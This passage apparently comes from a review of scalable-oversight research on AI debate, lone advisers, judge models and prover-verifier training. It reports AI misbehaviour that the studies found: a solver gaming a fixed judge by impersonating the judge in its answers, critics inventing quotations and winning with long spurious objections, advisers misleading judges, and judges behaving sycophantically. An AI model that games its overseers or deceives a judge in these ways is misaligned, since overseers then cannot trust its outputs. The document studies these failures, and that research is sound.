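A judge that sides with the better advocate is not necessarily misled, because that advocate may have made a better point. Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the real lawyers' arguments and had it argue against a copy of itself that had seen only the facts. The informed copy won more often in all eight tests, though the differences were mostly small, so legal substance does influence the judges. But the judges also respond to features that lawyers may not value. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other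 on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their judgments are a weak standard. Since these cases have no agreed right answer, the study measures influence but not how often that influence leads to error.

### Stronger debaters on both sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used questions with known answers and strengthened both debaters together. They took 13 language models and measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In each pairing, one model judged while another played both debaters, who defended opposite answers over three rounds. The judge won if it chose the right answer. From the results, Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a judge, J, and another as a debater, D, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The judge's chance of winning is then

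1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

On three of the four sets of questions, models with greater general ability had higher ratings as judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed about the same. On the fourth set, both ratings changed little. A given judge was therefore about as likely to be right with strong debaters as with weak ones. We would expect this if the liar and the opponent improve equally, so the result doesn't rule out that a liar who improves alone would do better.

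Engels and colleagues then extend these trends to a strongest model 400 Elo points above the first judge, adding models of intermediate strength as judges where that helps. They estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 to 13.5 percent in their three other games. They acknowledge that this comparison favors debate, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate is also an extrapolation, since the models in the debate experiment covered a range of only 274 points. It gives little reason to think a judge would do better than chance across a 400-point gap.

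### One stronger adviser

A lone adviser has no opponent to offset his extra ability. Khan and colleagues compared a single adviser with a pair of opposing debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about a text that the judge could not read. The researchers assigned the single adviser an answer to defend, which was right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. When Khan and colleagues strengthened both debaters, partly by generating many arguments and keeping the most persuasive (the best-of-n method from the discussion of search), the judges became more accurate.

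When a judge hears only one adviser, a more persuasive adviser can make her less accurate. Suppose the adviser is right half the time, and the judge follows him 80 percent of the time when he is right and 40 percent when he is wrong. She is then right in ½ × 80 + ½ × 60 = 70 percent of cases. If she follows a stronger adviser 95 percent of the time when he is right and 75 percent when he is wrong, she is right in only 60 percent. If she always followed him, she would be right half the time, however able he was.

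Carro and colleagues repeated the comparison with people in 2026. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, for example what US policy towards supersonic aircraft was in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 played either a lone adviser or both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose an answer, read one debate or questioned one adviser, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among those who read a debate, a statistically significant gain. Among those who questioned an adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be chance, although their confidence increased.

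The debate group started below 50 percent accuracy because the researchers recruited about half of the participants for holding a false general belief about the topic. Random guessing would therefore have produced more than half of the gain. Combining several participants' answers in a confidence-weighted vote worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after.

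An earlier experiment with people, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that judges were more accurate with debate than with a lone adviser. The correlation between the judges' final answers and the truth was 0.41 with debate and 0.20 with an adviser. Both experiments compared one capable speaker with two, but neither varied how capable the AI systems were, so they do not show how the difference would change as the speakers improved.

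A lone adviser can mislead AI judges too. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4 percent of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly by itself and 76.6 percent after talking to Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The legal experiments suggest one reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 11 percent of its verdicts when it read a one-sided argument on its own, but 55 percent when the argument came as a user's reply to its first verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, and a judge that hears two opposed advocates has no single user to agree with.

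### When a second speaker helps

Debate between two strong models does not help every judge. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weak AI judges evaluate debates between two stronger models on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. Carro and colleagues reported that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

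Carro and colleagues' own AI judges showed a similar pattern. After debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this could be chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The human judges benefited even though they were probably furthest behind the debaters, which is evidence against the idea that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate. Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap directly, and they suggest that the models had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers.

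*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers a program can check. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a copy of that model also acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Because the stronger model defended its own solution, it did not have to argue for an assigned answer it would reject, which would have handicapped it when it argued without a critic.

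The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting correct solutions and one for spotting incorrect ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving every solution.

| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
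| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

The small changes for the second and third pairs are consistent with no effect. The size of the gap in problem-solving ability does not explain them, since the code pair with the largest gap gained nothing and the one with the smallest gained a good deal. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could offer little help.

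Those two judges also used the critic badly. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It summarised the critic's opinion as evidence when it should have checked it. The judges in the successful pairs usually did their own checking, with or without a critic.

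In the successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by reducing the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from its opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A second independent adviser did not produce the same benefit in the two code pairs where the researchers tried it, so the gain did not come from extra computation alone. With only five pairs, the explanation is a hypothesis that fits the data. The critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking also went together in every pair, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

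### Training one side or both

In all these studies, the senders' skills were fixed before the judge evaluated them. Training a sender to persuade the judge is a harder test because it rewards whatever wins. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that a model trained alone learned to exploit its judge and that debate slowed this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and solved about two-thirds of the problems itself. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress.

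When the solver trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising after the solver's accuracy had begun to fall. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model trained as both solver and critic, so it improved in both roles. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lasted much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent when it trained alone and 77.3 percent when it trained on the true answers. It also stayed near the peak instead of declining, which matters because a developer without an answer key could not have known when to stop the solo training.

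In preliminary runs, using critics that were not trained alongside the solver worked no better than training the solver alone. This suggests that the critic has to improve as the solver does, as one would expect from the comparison between one stronger adviser and two stronger debaters.

Kenton and colleagues also widened the gap by weakening the judge, turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The lone solver then exploited it sooner. Adding a critic helped, but the weakened judge was still much less reliable than the normal judge with a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critic had not helped the normal judge, but it brought the weakened judge's accuracy nearly up to that level. The reply helped even though the speakers did not become more honest and both tried to manipulate the judge. The critic invented quotations from the solver's work, and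 the solver answered in capitals and accused the critic.

The critic can also mislead the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

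Researchers can also train the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover to give correct solutions and another to mislead a smaller verifier with wrong ones, while retraining the verifier to tell them apart. The verifier became harder to fool during training. Because the sender and the receiver both improved, the result does not show how well the misleading prover would have fooled a verifier that was not retrained.

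In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, where the judge was held fixed, an honest critic would also have had trouble. When they trained the critic on the true answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent to learn from. A critic can correctly identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince a weak judge, even when there is nothing hidden to find.
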